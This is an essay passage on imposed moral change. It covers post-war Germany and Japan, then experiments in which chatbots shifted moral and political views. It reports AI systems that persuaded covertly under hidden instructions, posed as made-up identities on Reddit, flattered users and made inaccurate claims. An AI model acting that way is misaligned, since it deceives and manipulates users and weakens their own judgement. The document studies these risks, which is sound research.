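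Both pairs of researchers think that punishment can backfire if the public finds it unfair, but their results support nearly opposite policies for an occupier. Voigtländer and Voth's results support pursuing the worst offenders and leaving most other people alone. Capoccia and Pop-Eleches's results support mild penalties for many people and suggest that severe ones did harm. Both could be right, since someone can oppose a one-party state and still dislike Jews, and the surveys were about forty years apart.

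Even within one team's work, the result can depend on the measure used. An earlier conference paper, *Lustration and Political Attitudes* (Capoccia and Pop-Eleches, 2014), reported that the tougher American approach had reduced support for a single-party regime. One possible explanation is that the American zone had more convictions for serious offences than the British zone and about twice as many convictions of fellow travellers. If convictions for serious offences reduced support for democracy and convictions of fellow travellers increased it, a comparison of whole zones could show either higher or lower support in the American zone.

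In their 2024 study of defendants, the researchers found that where tribunals had convicted few people, defendants were much less democratic than the general public, perhaps because the defendants felt singled out. This gap largely disappeared where convictions were common or procedures were fairer. The survey had asked only whether the respondent or a relative had suffered because of denazification, and the researchers counted men of 30 or over who said yes as defendants. They may therefore have missed defendants who thought their fines were fair.

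### How regional comparisons can mislead

Capoccia and Pop-Eleches had thousands of respondents but few levels of punishment to compare, because the western zones had only eleven Länder. A couple of unusual Länder could produce the whole pattern. They tried to rule this out by checking who was most affected. In 1957, the pattern was stronger among people who would have heard more about the tribunals because they followed the news, had many acquaintances or often went bowling. That makes a coincidence less likely, but people who follow the news may also respond more to other events in their region.

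Voigtländer and Voth must account for a longer gap, because half a century of migration, schooling and local politics separates the tribunals from their surveys. In December 1946, Bavaria had the smallest share of racists and antisemites of the three Länder surveyed in the American zone, at 59%, compared with 63% in Hesse and 65% in Württemberg-Baden. Fifty years later, parts of Bavaria were among the most antisemitic places in Germany. The questions had changed and the early differences were small, but American policy alone can't explain why parts of Bavaria stood out, because all three Länder had been under American rule. The low figure for the Soviet zone is even harder to interpret, since forty years of communist rule followed the occupation. A low score on one prejudice also doesn't mean that a region is liberal in general. Morina notes that the far-right AfD now gets above-average support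 in eastern Germany.

*A Glimpse of Freedom* (Martinez, Jessen and Xu, 2022) makes a cleaner comparison. When the war ended, American and British troops held about 40% of the area that the Allies had promised to the Soviet Union, and they left within about two months. The line between the armies depended on hurried military decisions, so the towns on either side were much alike. In 1953, when East Germans rose against their government, towns that western troops had briefly occupied were about 15 percentage points more likely to have protests. People there later remembered the western occupation as better run. The study doesn't test tribunals or schoolbooks, but it suggests that the way occupiers govern can influence people even without lessons.

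### Japan's imposed constitution

In February 1946, MacArthur rejected the Japanese cabinet's cautious plan to revise the 1889 constitution and told his own staff to write a new one, which they did in about a week. Their draft reduced the emperor to a symbol, renounced war, guaranteed women equal rights and prohibited censorship. American officers told the cabinet that accepting the draft was the best way to protect the emperor, and that MacArthur might otherwise put it to the public himself. In March the cabinet published a version as its own work, and MacArthur's censors stopped newspapers from reporting that Americans had written the draft.

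In May, the newspaper *Mainichi* published a poll of 2,000 educated people, in which 85% supported the emperor's new role and 70% supported renouncing war. The sample left out most of the population, and even these respondents could not have read an open debate about where the draft came from. But 28% said there was no need to renounce war, so people evidently felt free to disagree with what the draft said. It also matters that the ministers the Americans threatened were unelected, and that they gave in partly because they feared voters would like the draft better than they did.

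A newly elected lower house approved the constitution in August by 421 votes to 8, after making additions that included a right to a minimum standard of living. The house genuinely debated the draft, though the purge had barred most of the previous members from standing for election.

Women's suffrage was much less foreign to Japan than the constitution's origin suggests. Ichikawa Fusae and other Japanese women founded a suffrage league in 1924. In 1931, the lower house passed a bill giving women the vote in local elections, but the House of Peers rejected it. Ten days after the emperor announced the surrender, Ichikawa and others formed a new committee to press for the vote. The cabinet agreed to women's suffrage in October 1945, just before MacArthur demanded it, and 39 women won seats the following April. The Americans then barred Ichikawa from public life for three years because of her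 wartime work with the government. The occupation seems to have helped the reform more by removing the people who were blocking it than by persuading anyone of its merits.

After independence in 1952, the Japanese could change what the Americans had left. Conservatives have wanted to revise the constitution ever since, but an amendment needs two thirds of both houses and then a majority in a referendum. In 1955, the two Socialist parties won 156 of the 467 seats in the lower house, just enough to block one. Later, Prime Minister Abe Shinzo wanted an amendment mentioning Japan's armed forces to be in force by 2020, but he failed too. Nobody has ever amended the constitution. Its survival is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks, because just over a third of the members of either house can block an amendment even if everyone else supports it.

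Ordinary laws are a better test, since a simple majority could repeal them. In the 1950s, Japanese governments put the police back under central control and abolished elected school boards, but they kept the land reform that had turned tenant farmers into owners. West Germans were similarly selective. Winkler mentions that they undid the occupiers' reforms of the civil service and of the rules on who may practise a trade. People who reject some of an occupier's reforms and keep others are making their own choices, so the reforms they keep are more plausibly theirs.

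### Seventy imposed changes of regime

*Forced to Be Free?* (Monten and Downes, 2013) examines seventy twentieth-century cases in which foreigners replaced a country's government. It finds that reforms such as sponsoring elections weren't enough to produce democracy. Foreigners rarely succeeded unless the country was economically developed and fairly homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. Their summary, published by the Belfer Center, reports that on average these countries gained little democracy compared with similar countries whose governments foreigners had not replaced. This comparison matters because powerful states don't choose their targets at random.

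Germany and Japan met all three conditions. Both had been industrial countries before the bombing, had few ethnic minorities by 1945, and had held contested elections under wide male suffrage. They are therefore poor models for a country that lacks these advantages.

The two successes refute the claim that democracy can't last if foreigners impose it. But they can't show how much re-education helped, because countries with such advantages might have become democratic without it. Suppose such a country has an 80% chance of becoming a stable democracy after total defeat without re-education, and a 90% chance with it. The chance that two such countries both succeed is 64% (0.8 × 0.8) without re-education and 81% (0.9 × 0.9) with it. Two successes are likely either way, so they are only weak evidence that re-education made a difference.

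Italy comes fairly close to providing a better test, that of a defeated country that received less re-education. The Allies occupied it too, but Italians carried out a half-hearted purge, amnestied most fascists in 1946 and had an elected assembly write their constitution. Italy also remained a democracy. This suggests that democracy didn't require millions of questionnaires or a constitution drafted by foreigners, though Italians, unlike Germans, had removed their own dictator in 1943.

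### Why the new values lasted

Defeat alone can't explain West Germany's change, because Germany had also lost a war in 1918, and its first democracy lasted less than fifteen years. Winkler points out that generals, judges and landowners kept their influence after 1918, and many Germans believed that traitors at home had caused the defeat. In 1945, foreign troops occupied the whole country, and few people could believe that again. The great landowners of the east, who had helped bring down the first democracy, lost their estates to Poland and the Soviet Union or to land reform. Persuasion could hardly have achieved this, so force contributed something. But Winkler doesn't consider the purges under denazification a success. In Bavaria in 1951, 94% of judges and prosecutors were former Nazis.

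He gives more weight to earlier democratic experience. Konrad Adenauer, the first chancellor, and other leading politicians had seen the first republic fail. German delegates wrote the new constitution, subject to Allied approval, and tried to correct the old one's faults. For example, parliament can now remove a chancellor only by electing a successor. Japan had less democratic experience, but it had political parties, universal male suffrage from 1925 and campaigners such as Ichikawa.

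Prosperity helped too. West Germany's economy boomed from the early 1950s to the mid-1960s, which made it easier to absorb millions of refugees and drew voters away from extremist parties. Germany's first republic had collapsed during a depression. But the boom coincided with a new constitution and an alliance with the West, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Rising wages also better explain why people were content with democracy than why Germans came to regard the Holocaust as a crime their country had to answer for.

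Another possibility is that few adults changed their minds and younger people replaced them. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) found that about 3.6% of people born outside the 1930s were committed antisemites. Among people born in the 1930s, who grew up under the Nazis and made up about 17% of the sample, the share was about 5.8 percentage points higher, or 9.4%. The overall share was therefore about 4.6% (0.17 × 9.4% + 0.83 × 3.6%). If people like the rest of the sample replaced those born in the 1930s, the overall share would fall to 3.6% without anyone changing their mind.

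However, generational replacement only works if the young learn something different, and how they learn it also matters. The Nazis had controlled what children heard at school and in youth groups, and the same study still found effects sixty years later. If the new schools had drilled pupils in the opposite beliefs, the result would have been better but the process would have been much the same.

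The process in West Germany was more open than that. In October 1945, Protestant church leaders publicly confessed that Germans had brought "infinite wrong" on other peoples, and many churchgoers objected. During the 1950s, people said little about what they or their neighbours had done, but they wanted to talk about public affairs. *The Arts of Democratization* describes the Wednesday Discussions, open debates held in Cologne's railway station throughout the decade. From about 1960, a new generation asked harder questions, and German prosecutors put guards from Auschwitz on trial. Winkler thinks the Holocaust became widely accepted as the central event of the century only after a public dispute among historians in 1986.

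Japan's public debate about the war has been less conclusive than Germany's. The historian Ienaga Saburo first sued the government in 1965 for censoring his textbook, including passages about Japanese atrocities. In 1997, the Supreme Court ruled partly in his favour. Japanese politicians still disagree about how to describe the war, and some still say the constitution was imposed by foreigners.

These later debates meet a process standard far better than the occupations do, because people could hear the other side. In 1951, Ernst von Salomon published *Der Fragebogen* ("The Questionnaire"), an 800-page memoir that mocked denazification and compared the Nuremberg tribunal to Nazi courts. It sold 250,000 copies in two years. Germans who later accepted their country's guilt did so after the case against it had been widely read. Their later views don't justify everything the occupiers did, any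 more than the grandchildren's approval justified the governor's threats in the village. But Germans could have this debate only because the Allies had destroyed a government that executed people for much milder dissent.

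## How far conversations with AI change moral views

Germans debated their country's guilt in public for decades, and anyone could read the opposing arguments. A conversation with a chatbot takes minutes and is usually private, so nobody else is there to object if the chatbot argues badly or dishonestly. Researchers have run many experiments on how far such conversations change people's views.

The experiments variously measure factual beliefs, policy opinions and moral judgements. People can check a factual belief, such as the belief that the Moon landings happened, against the evidence. A policy opinion, such as support for denser housing, mixes facts with values. People may still disagree about a moral judgement, such as how wrong it is for a manager to promote an incompetent relative, even when they agree on all the facts. Most of the large experiments are about policies, and those on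 moral judgement are much smaller.

### A chatbot with a hidden aim

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 people in Hong Kong. Each participant read eight descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, and rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the behaviour and tried to change the rating. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the behaviour again, and 47 of them rated it a third time about two weeks later.

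The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. The chatbot's instructions described it as neutral, but also required it to "subtly influence" the rating and never reveal the direction. The average ratings below are for the 26 people who experienced both kinds of persuasion and came back two weeks later.

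| What the chatbot did | Before | Right afterwards | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Urged leniency** | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| **Urged strictness** | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| **Talked about something else** | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were small enough to be due to chance. Participants' views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed much less consistently.

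The chatbot's instructions suggested real considerations, such as the wrongdoer's motives or whether the harm could be undone. But the chatbot would have argued the opposite if the participant had started with a different number. A friend who argued like that would not seem to care whether the teacher had done wrong.

### Whether the ratings would have moved anyway

An unusually high or low rating is often partly due to chance, such as a bad mood or a careless reading. The next rating then tends to be closer to the average, even if nobody has argued with the person. This is regression to the mean, and here it would look just like persuasion, because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale. If two sets of ratings have a correlation of r and the same spread, the expected later rating is:

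average + r × (first rating − average)

The average first rating in the study was about 6.06. If the correlation (r) between first and later ratings were 0.7, ratings that began at 7.49 would fall to about 7.06 without any persuasion, and ratings that began at 3.19 would rise to about 4.05. Regression to the mean would then explain most of the two-week shift towards leniency and more than half of the shift towards strictness, though the true correlation may be higher or lower.

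The steady average in the control rounds doesn't rule this out, because high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up would cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore split the control rounds by whether the first rating was high or low. Right after the conversation, the control ratings in both groups had barely changed, while the ratings the chatbot had argued about had moved. This is good evidence of an immediate effect.

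The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Two weeks later, control ratings that had begun above 5 had also fallen, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. The ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed level over the same period, as the researchers point out, but this means the gap between the two groups narrowed. Their check compares only the second rating with the third, while a test of lasting persuasion should compare the groups on the whole change from the first rating to the third.

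In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) also let most participants' first answers determine which way a chatbot argued. They warn that the before-and-after change in such a design is not a clean estimate of persuasion. Choosing the direction at random would have avoided the problem.

Even the immediate effect may not be due to the chatbot's hidden aim. Five minutes of thinking about why a teacher might hit a pupil could soften an extreme rating, whoever leads the discussion. A better control would have been a chatbot that discussed the same teacher without trying to change anyone's mind.

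Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because they rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people can like someone they know is trying to win them over. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) asked users directly whether their chatbot was trying to persuade them. People whose chatbot secretly argued with them were slightly more likely to say it was, though they trusted it about as much as other users did.

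### Chatbots with a moral theory

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem of regression by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with their chatbot and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

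In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, and in the other half it would not. Let a be the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the benefit is too small, and b the share they reject when the benefit outweighs the harm. The method scores concern for consequences as U = a − b and attachment to rules as D = b / (1 − U). If a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, the person scores 0.3 for consequences and about 0.86 for rules.

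The two groups began with similar scores. Right after the conversations, they differed by 0.90 of a standard deviation on rules and 0.98 on consequences, both in the direction the chatbots had argued. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. This is better evidence than Teng's that a chatbot can change moral judgements for at least two weeks. But participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may simply have repeated their earlier answers from memory.

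In a second study, 274 Americans also rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and limits on gun ownership. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 by strengthening their attachment to rules. The other chatbot had no such effect. This estimate is more tentative than the finding that judgements shifted, because it depends on a correlation between attachment to rules and views on policy.

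If a discussion of imaginary dilemmas changes someone's view of vaccination, the process isn't necessarily at fault, because a person who accepts a moral rule ought to apply it to other cases. But Ammann's test requires that people can slow or redirect a change in their values, which is difficult if they don't see where the discussion is leading.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 130 people in Japan judged whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person to save five, in one case by diverting a runaway trolley and in another by pushing a man off a footbridge. They then saw arguments against their answer, written by ChatGPT. About 32% reversed their judgement in the first case and 37% in the second. Some might have done so without the arguments, just by thinking again.

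People who had been less confident were more likely to change their minds, as one would expect if they were weighing reasons. But in the footbridge case, older people with lower scores on cognitive tests were also more likely to side with the chatbot. An open, reasoned argument may therefore succeed partly because the listener can't answer it.

### Persuasion by facts

In the best-known experiment on factual belief, from 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had an OpenAI model argue with more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence that convinced them, and the model replied to that evidence. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 review of nine trials in which such conversations reduced belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

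This process has a lot in its favour because the chatbot responds to the person's own reasons with claims they can look up. But the same technique works for falsehoods. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that chatbots have persuaded people both to adopt and to give up conspiracy beliefs.

The largest study of policy opinions is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 issues. Models told only to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Models told to reframe an issue in terms of the listener's moral values moved opinion less than those told only to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual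 added less than a point. Extra training sometimes made a bigger difference.

The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. The number of claims seems to have mattered more than whether they were true.

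In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI changed opinions more than any group of human persuaders they tested, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. The speed and length of its replies may help explain why. A typical AI reply had 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

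Participants could also hardly tell when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

This is a serious problem for anyone who judges moral change by its process. The conversations looked like deliberation because participants received arguments and could reply, but hardly anyone can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. Such conversations seem to persuade people almost as well with false claims as with true ones. Like the governor's decree in the village, the conversations are therefore weak evidence that the new opinion is better.

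### When warnings help

An AI system can also influence people without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant changed both what these people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

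A later project tested how biased auto-complete suggestions affect views on questions such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw the suggestions moved almost half a point towards the assistant's side on a five-point scale. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved. About three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a disclaimer that AI can make mistakes didn't prevent the shift. Someone who writes an essay this way may think the resulting opinion is their own, and they have no opponent whose motives they might question.

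Warnings work better when the chatbot argues openly. Orchinik and Rand told some of their 3,208 participants that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. This warning cut the change in political opinions by about half. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no clear further difference.

But suspicion can also make people resist good arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot instructed not to deceive anyone argued for views that most academic economists share. People who thought it was politically biased were harder to persuade.

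Warnings seem to do much less against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. The chatbot was instructed to treat their behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". Some participants saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These participants trusted the chatbot less, but the researchers found no clear change in how strongly they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to apologise. The results don't rule out a small benefit from the banner, up to about a fifth of a standard deviation.

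The banner disclosed the chatbot's bias but did not remove its influence. This conversation would meet a process standard that required only disclosure, even though the chatbot would have praised almost anything the person had done.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. The accounts left more than 1,700 comments. For some of these, a model first guessed the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

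The accounts also used made-up identities, including a male survivor of rape and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers falsely told the model that the users had consented. The moderators told members about the experiment in April 2025. After the resulting outcry, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

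Their draft had reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. The study took place on a real forum whose users didn't know they were in it, but the comparison with humans is rough because nobody randomly assigned posts to a human or an AI, and many people on a forum reply quickly and without much effort. A delta also records only what someone said that day, so it doesn't show what they believed a month later.

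The posters knew the comments were meant to change their minds, because they had asked for that. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that anyone who defines manipulation as hidden influence has to specify what must be hidden, such as the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or how the influence was generated. On Reddit, the researchers hid who was speaking. This hardly matters if a comment gives a statistic and a link that the reader can check, but it matters a great deal if a poster changes their mind about sexual violence because they believe a survivor disagrees with them, since the survivor's invented experience was part of the evidence.

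### How much of the change lasts

Several teams contacted their participants again.

| Study | Right afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral dilemmas** (Lyu and colleagues) | Groups differed by 0.90 and 0.98 of a standard deviation | 0.53 and 0.73 after two weeks |
| **British policies, 2025** (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Full effect | 36–42% of it after a month |
| **British policies, 2026** (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |

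Most of the effect on policy opinions disappeared within a year, so a follow-up after two weeks can make a change look more permanent than it is. Human persuaders did worse, with an effect that fell from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Nobody knows yet whether effects on moral judgements fade at the same rate. If they do, much of what these experiments measured was not lasting moral change. A single conversation seems to have little lasting effect, though the effects of repeated conversations might add up.

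People can also change their opinions without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models asked 14,779 British adults to take steps such as signing a real petition or donating money. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, this research found that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. In their own fundraising experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

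### What happens in ordinary use

In most of these experiments, researchers pay people to have the conversation. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when users mostly choose their own topics. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, they had some of the chatbots argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Other participants used a normal chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

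The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote, these shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. Four in ten people in the covert group never received the argument, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about economics. Those who received it moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a full discussion. The covert group also became slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot.

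This is strong evidence that a company could not easily change its users' politics with a hidden instruction. The study may even overstate the danger, since the researchers chose a topic on which opinions should be easy to change. But participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, and a company could train a model to persuade rather than only instruct it to.

Chatbots are not always more persuasive than the methods campaigns already use. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements in an experiment with 5,267 people. On immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, the chatbot was no more persuasive overall than the advertisements.

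These findings are less reassuring about personal morality than about politics. A chatbot with a hidden bias on basic income can influence people's views on it only when the subject comes up. But someone who asks whether they were wrong to leave their sister out of a family holiday has already raised the moral question and wants an answer. A chatbot that always sides with the user can influence them in every such conversation, and the sister isn't there to give her version.

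## Applying the process test to AI systems

Someone who left their sister out of a family holiday could also ask a friend whether that was wrong. A biased friend gives bad advice to a few people, and the sister may know the friend well enough to guess what the friend said. An AI system can give the same bad advice to millions of people, and none of them can easily find out where its bias came from.

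A bias may come from a developer, since companies that build products on OpenAI's models write instructions that the model follows throughout a conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how its models should behave, acknowledges that users may not know about these instructions and may not share the developer's goals. A bias can also come from training, without anyone having chosen it. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people who are told that their sister was being difficult may rate that answer highly.

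Users also see only their own conversations. Mara could overhear what her vegan housemates told other guests, but if an assistant tells each sister that she was right, neither will know it told the other the same unless they compare conversations. The questions about Mara's information, pressure and alternatives still apply to someone who consults an assistant. Anyone judging the process also has to ask what the developers rewarded in training, who wrote the system's instructions, and what it tells other users.

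### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers how a system could manipulate people even though nobody designed it to. It describes four things to look for, each of which is hard to check.

| | What it means for an AI system | Why it is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Incentive** | Changing people's beliefs or behaviour would earn the system more reward in training. | A system may never learn to exploit an incentive, or it may copy manipulative human writing without one. |
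| **Intent** | The system chooses what to do through something like planning for its effect on a goal. | Researchers can't simply read off a language model's goals or its picture of the world. |
| **Covertness** | People don't know how the system is trying to change them. | Users may be mistaken, and asking them can suggest the answer. |
| **Harm** | People would have been better off without the influence. | Nobody knows how they would have changed anyway. |

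Researchers can look for an incentive to influence users by drawing a diagram of how a system's choices lead to its reward. If one path runs through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state. A video platform that maximises watch time over many months gains if this week's videos make Finley more eager to watch next week's. An assistant trained on ratings gains if users come away feeling that they were right. Carroll and colleagues don't think an incentive is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. But developers can look for one before anybody uses the system, and they can remove it, for example by penalising influence on users during training.

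The concept of intent is harder to apply to a machine than to a campaigner who knowingly offers bad reasons. Carroll and colleagues discuss the suggestion of checking whether a system adapts when its actions stop having the same effect. If an assistant fails to convince someone with an argument, and then reliably switches to flattery, it is behaving as if persuading them were its goal. This test doesn't require deciding whether it has a mind. Carroll and colleagues also insist that the assistant's designers remain responsible for what it does.

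A process test that includes harm also judges the outcome. Measuring harm against a person's original views would count every change as harm, including what people learn from the news. Some researchers therefore try to estimate how people would have changed without the system, but even with a perfect estimate, they would have to decide which change was better. It seems clearer to ask about harm separately, because the surgeon who reshaped the patient's nose wronged the patient even though the patient was delighted with the result.

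### Who does the judging

In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and two other institutions published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how often conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, might weaken people's control over their own lives. The study defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. For example, someone deciding whether to support clearing a forest might know all the facts, but an assistant might pressure them, without their noticing, into thinking economic needs should come first.

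The researchers took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small AI model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for their potential to disempower the user. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

Their rule for value judgements depends mainly on who does the judging. There is no distortion if the assistant offers several perspectives and helps users clarify what they value. In mild cases, users sometimes ask for its opinion but keep the final say. In moderate cases, they regularly ask it to decide what is right, or whether they are good people. In severe cases, they systematically hand their moral judgement over to it. So a woman who becomes a vegetarian after arguing with Claude about meat may show no distortion. She may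 show a good deal if she keeps asking for its verdict, even if she never changes her mind.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which concerned beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases involving value judgements were rarer, but appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues also examined 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements. Users nearly always asked for the assistant's verdict and seldom argued with it. Most often the assistant was judging someone in the user's life, and it called some users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side.

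These rates are approximate because one Claude model rated conversations with other Claude models. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that counts rating a severe case as moderate as agreement. The first screening also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

The researchers found signs that some users had actually adopted false beliefs (0.048% of conversations) or acted against their own values (0.018%), but no case in which a user's value judgement had become distorted. The lack of such cases is not very reassuring, because the researchers could recognise one only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed would probably be pleased with the change, like the grandchildren in the village.

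The idea of authenticity raises a further problem, because Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves. Suppose a man sincerely believes that his wife should obey him, and an AI assistant persuades him otherwise. His new judgement conflicts with his earlier values, so it looks inauthentic, although he may have learned something. Ammann's test suits this case better, because it depends on whether he could have slowed or redirected the change. Sharma and colleagues' four levels are closer to this test than their definition is.

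Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than average. The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Developers use such models to reward an assistant during training. Although this one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. This is evidence of the kind of incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe. But some people may want to defer to somebody, as many do to a priest, and Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as wrong in itself.

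### Three points in a referendum

Suppose a country of 10 million voters is about to vote on a moral reform, such as a ban on factory farming. Without AI, 48.5% would vote yes. But 60% of the voters ask the same AI assistant about it, which raises support among them by five percentage points. Overall support therefore rises by three points (0.6 × 5), or a net 300,000 votes, to 51.5%, and the reform passes.

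Each conversation may pass the test for individuals. The voters asked for help, the assistant told them nothing false, they could argue back, and most of them didn't change their vote. But if the assistant had leaned the other way by the same amount, only 45.5% would have voted yes. The result depended on a lean that perhaps nobody chose and no voter could see.

Human advisers also have biases, but these partly cancel out. If each of the 6 million had asked a different friend, and every friend had been equally likely to raise or lower the chance of a yes vote by five points, the net effect would typically have been about 120 votes. A single assistant has the same bias in every conversation, so the votes are correlated, and the majority is much weaker evidence that the reform is right.

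A popular television channel could do the same, but the reform's opponents can watch the channel, complain about what it leaves out and ask for time to reply. They can't reply to 6 million private conversations. Researchers could give them some chance by putting the same questions to the assistant while posing as different kinds of voter, and publishing the answers before the vote. Competing assistants would help too, unless their developers had trained them on much the same text and ratings.

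The lean isn't necessarily a fault. If many voters wrongly believed that the ban would cause a famine, an accurate assistant would raise support for it, and so would a good newspaper. The lean is a fault if the assistant would not have moved voters the other way had the facts favoured the other side. The five-point effect is also only an assumption. In the eight-week experiment with covert persuasion, the effect was equivalent to about one point, which would leave the reform short of a majority, at 49.1%.

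### AI that helps groups deliberate

An assistant can also work for a whole group, with everyone seeing what it writes. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described such a system, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. People in small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several statements meant to express the group's common ground, predicted how each member would rank them, and picked the one with the best combined ranking. Members criticised the statement, and the system revised it. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

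This avoids the worst feature of the referendum, since members can object to a statement that everyone has read. But the members never spoke to one another, and Jürgen Habermas wanted people to hold the discussion themselves. The system was also designed to find statements that members would endorse, and it didn't check the facts in them, so it might have given five brothers-in-law in the village a statement they could all endorse about why widows should leave.

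AI can play a smaller part, such as suggesting how to word a message. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues had a model suggest more considerate wordings to people arguing online about gun control. Their opponents rated the conversation more highly, and nobody's views on guns changed noticeably. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), by Daniel Jarrett and colleagues, went much further and trained models to stand in for individual people in a discussion. This would let far more people take part, in a sense. But the people represented would not hear the other side, so the models could express only what those people already thought or what the models predicted they would come to think.

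### How an assistant can block change

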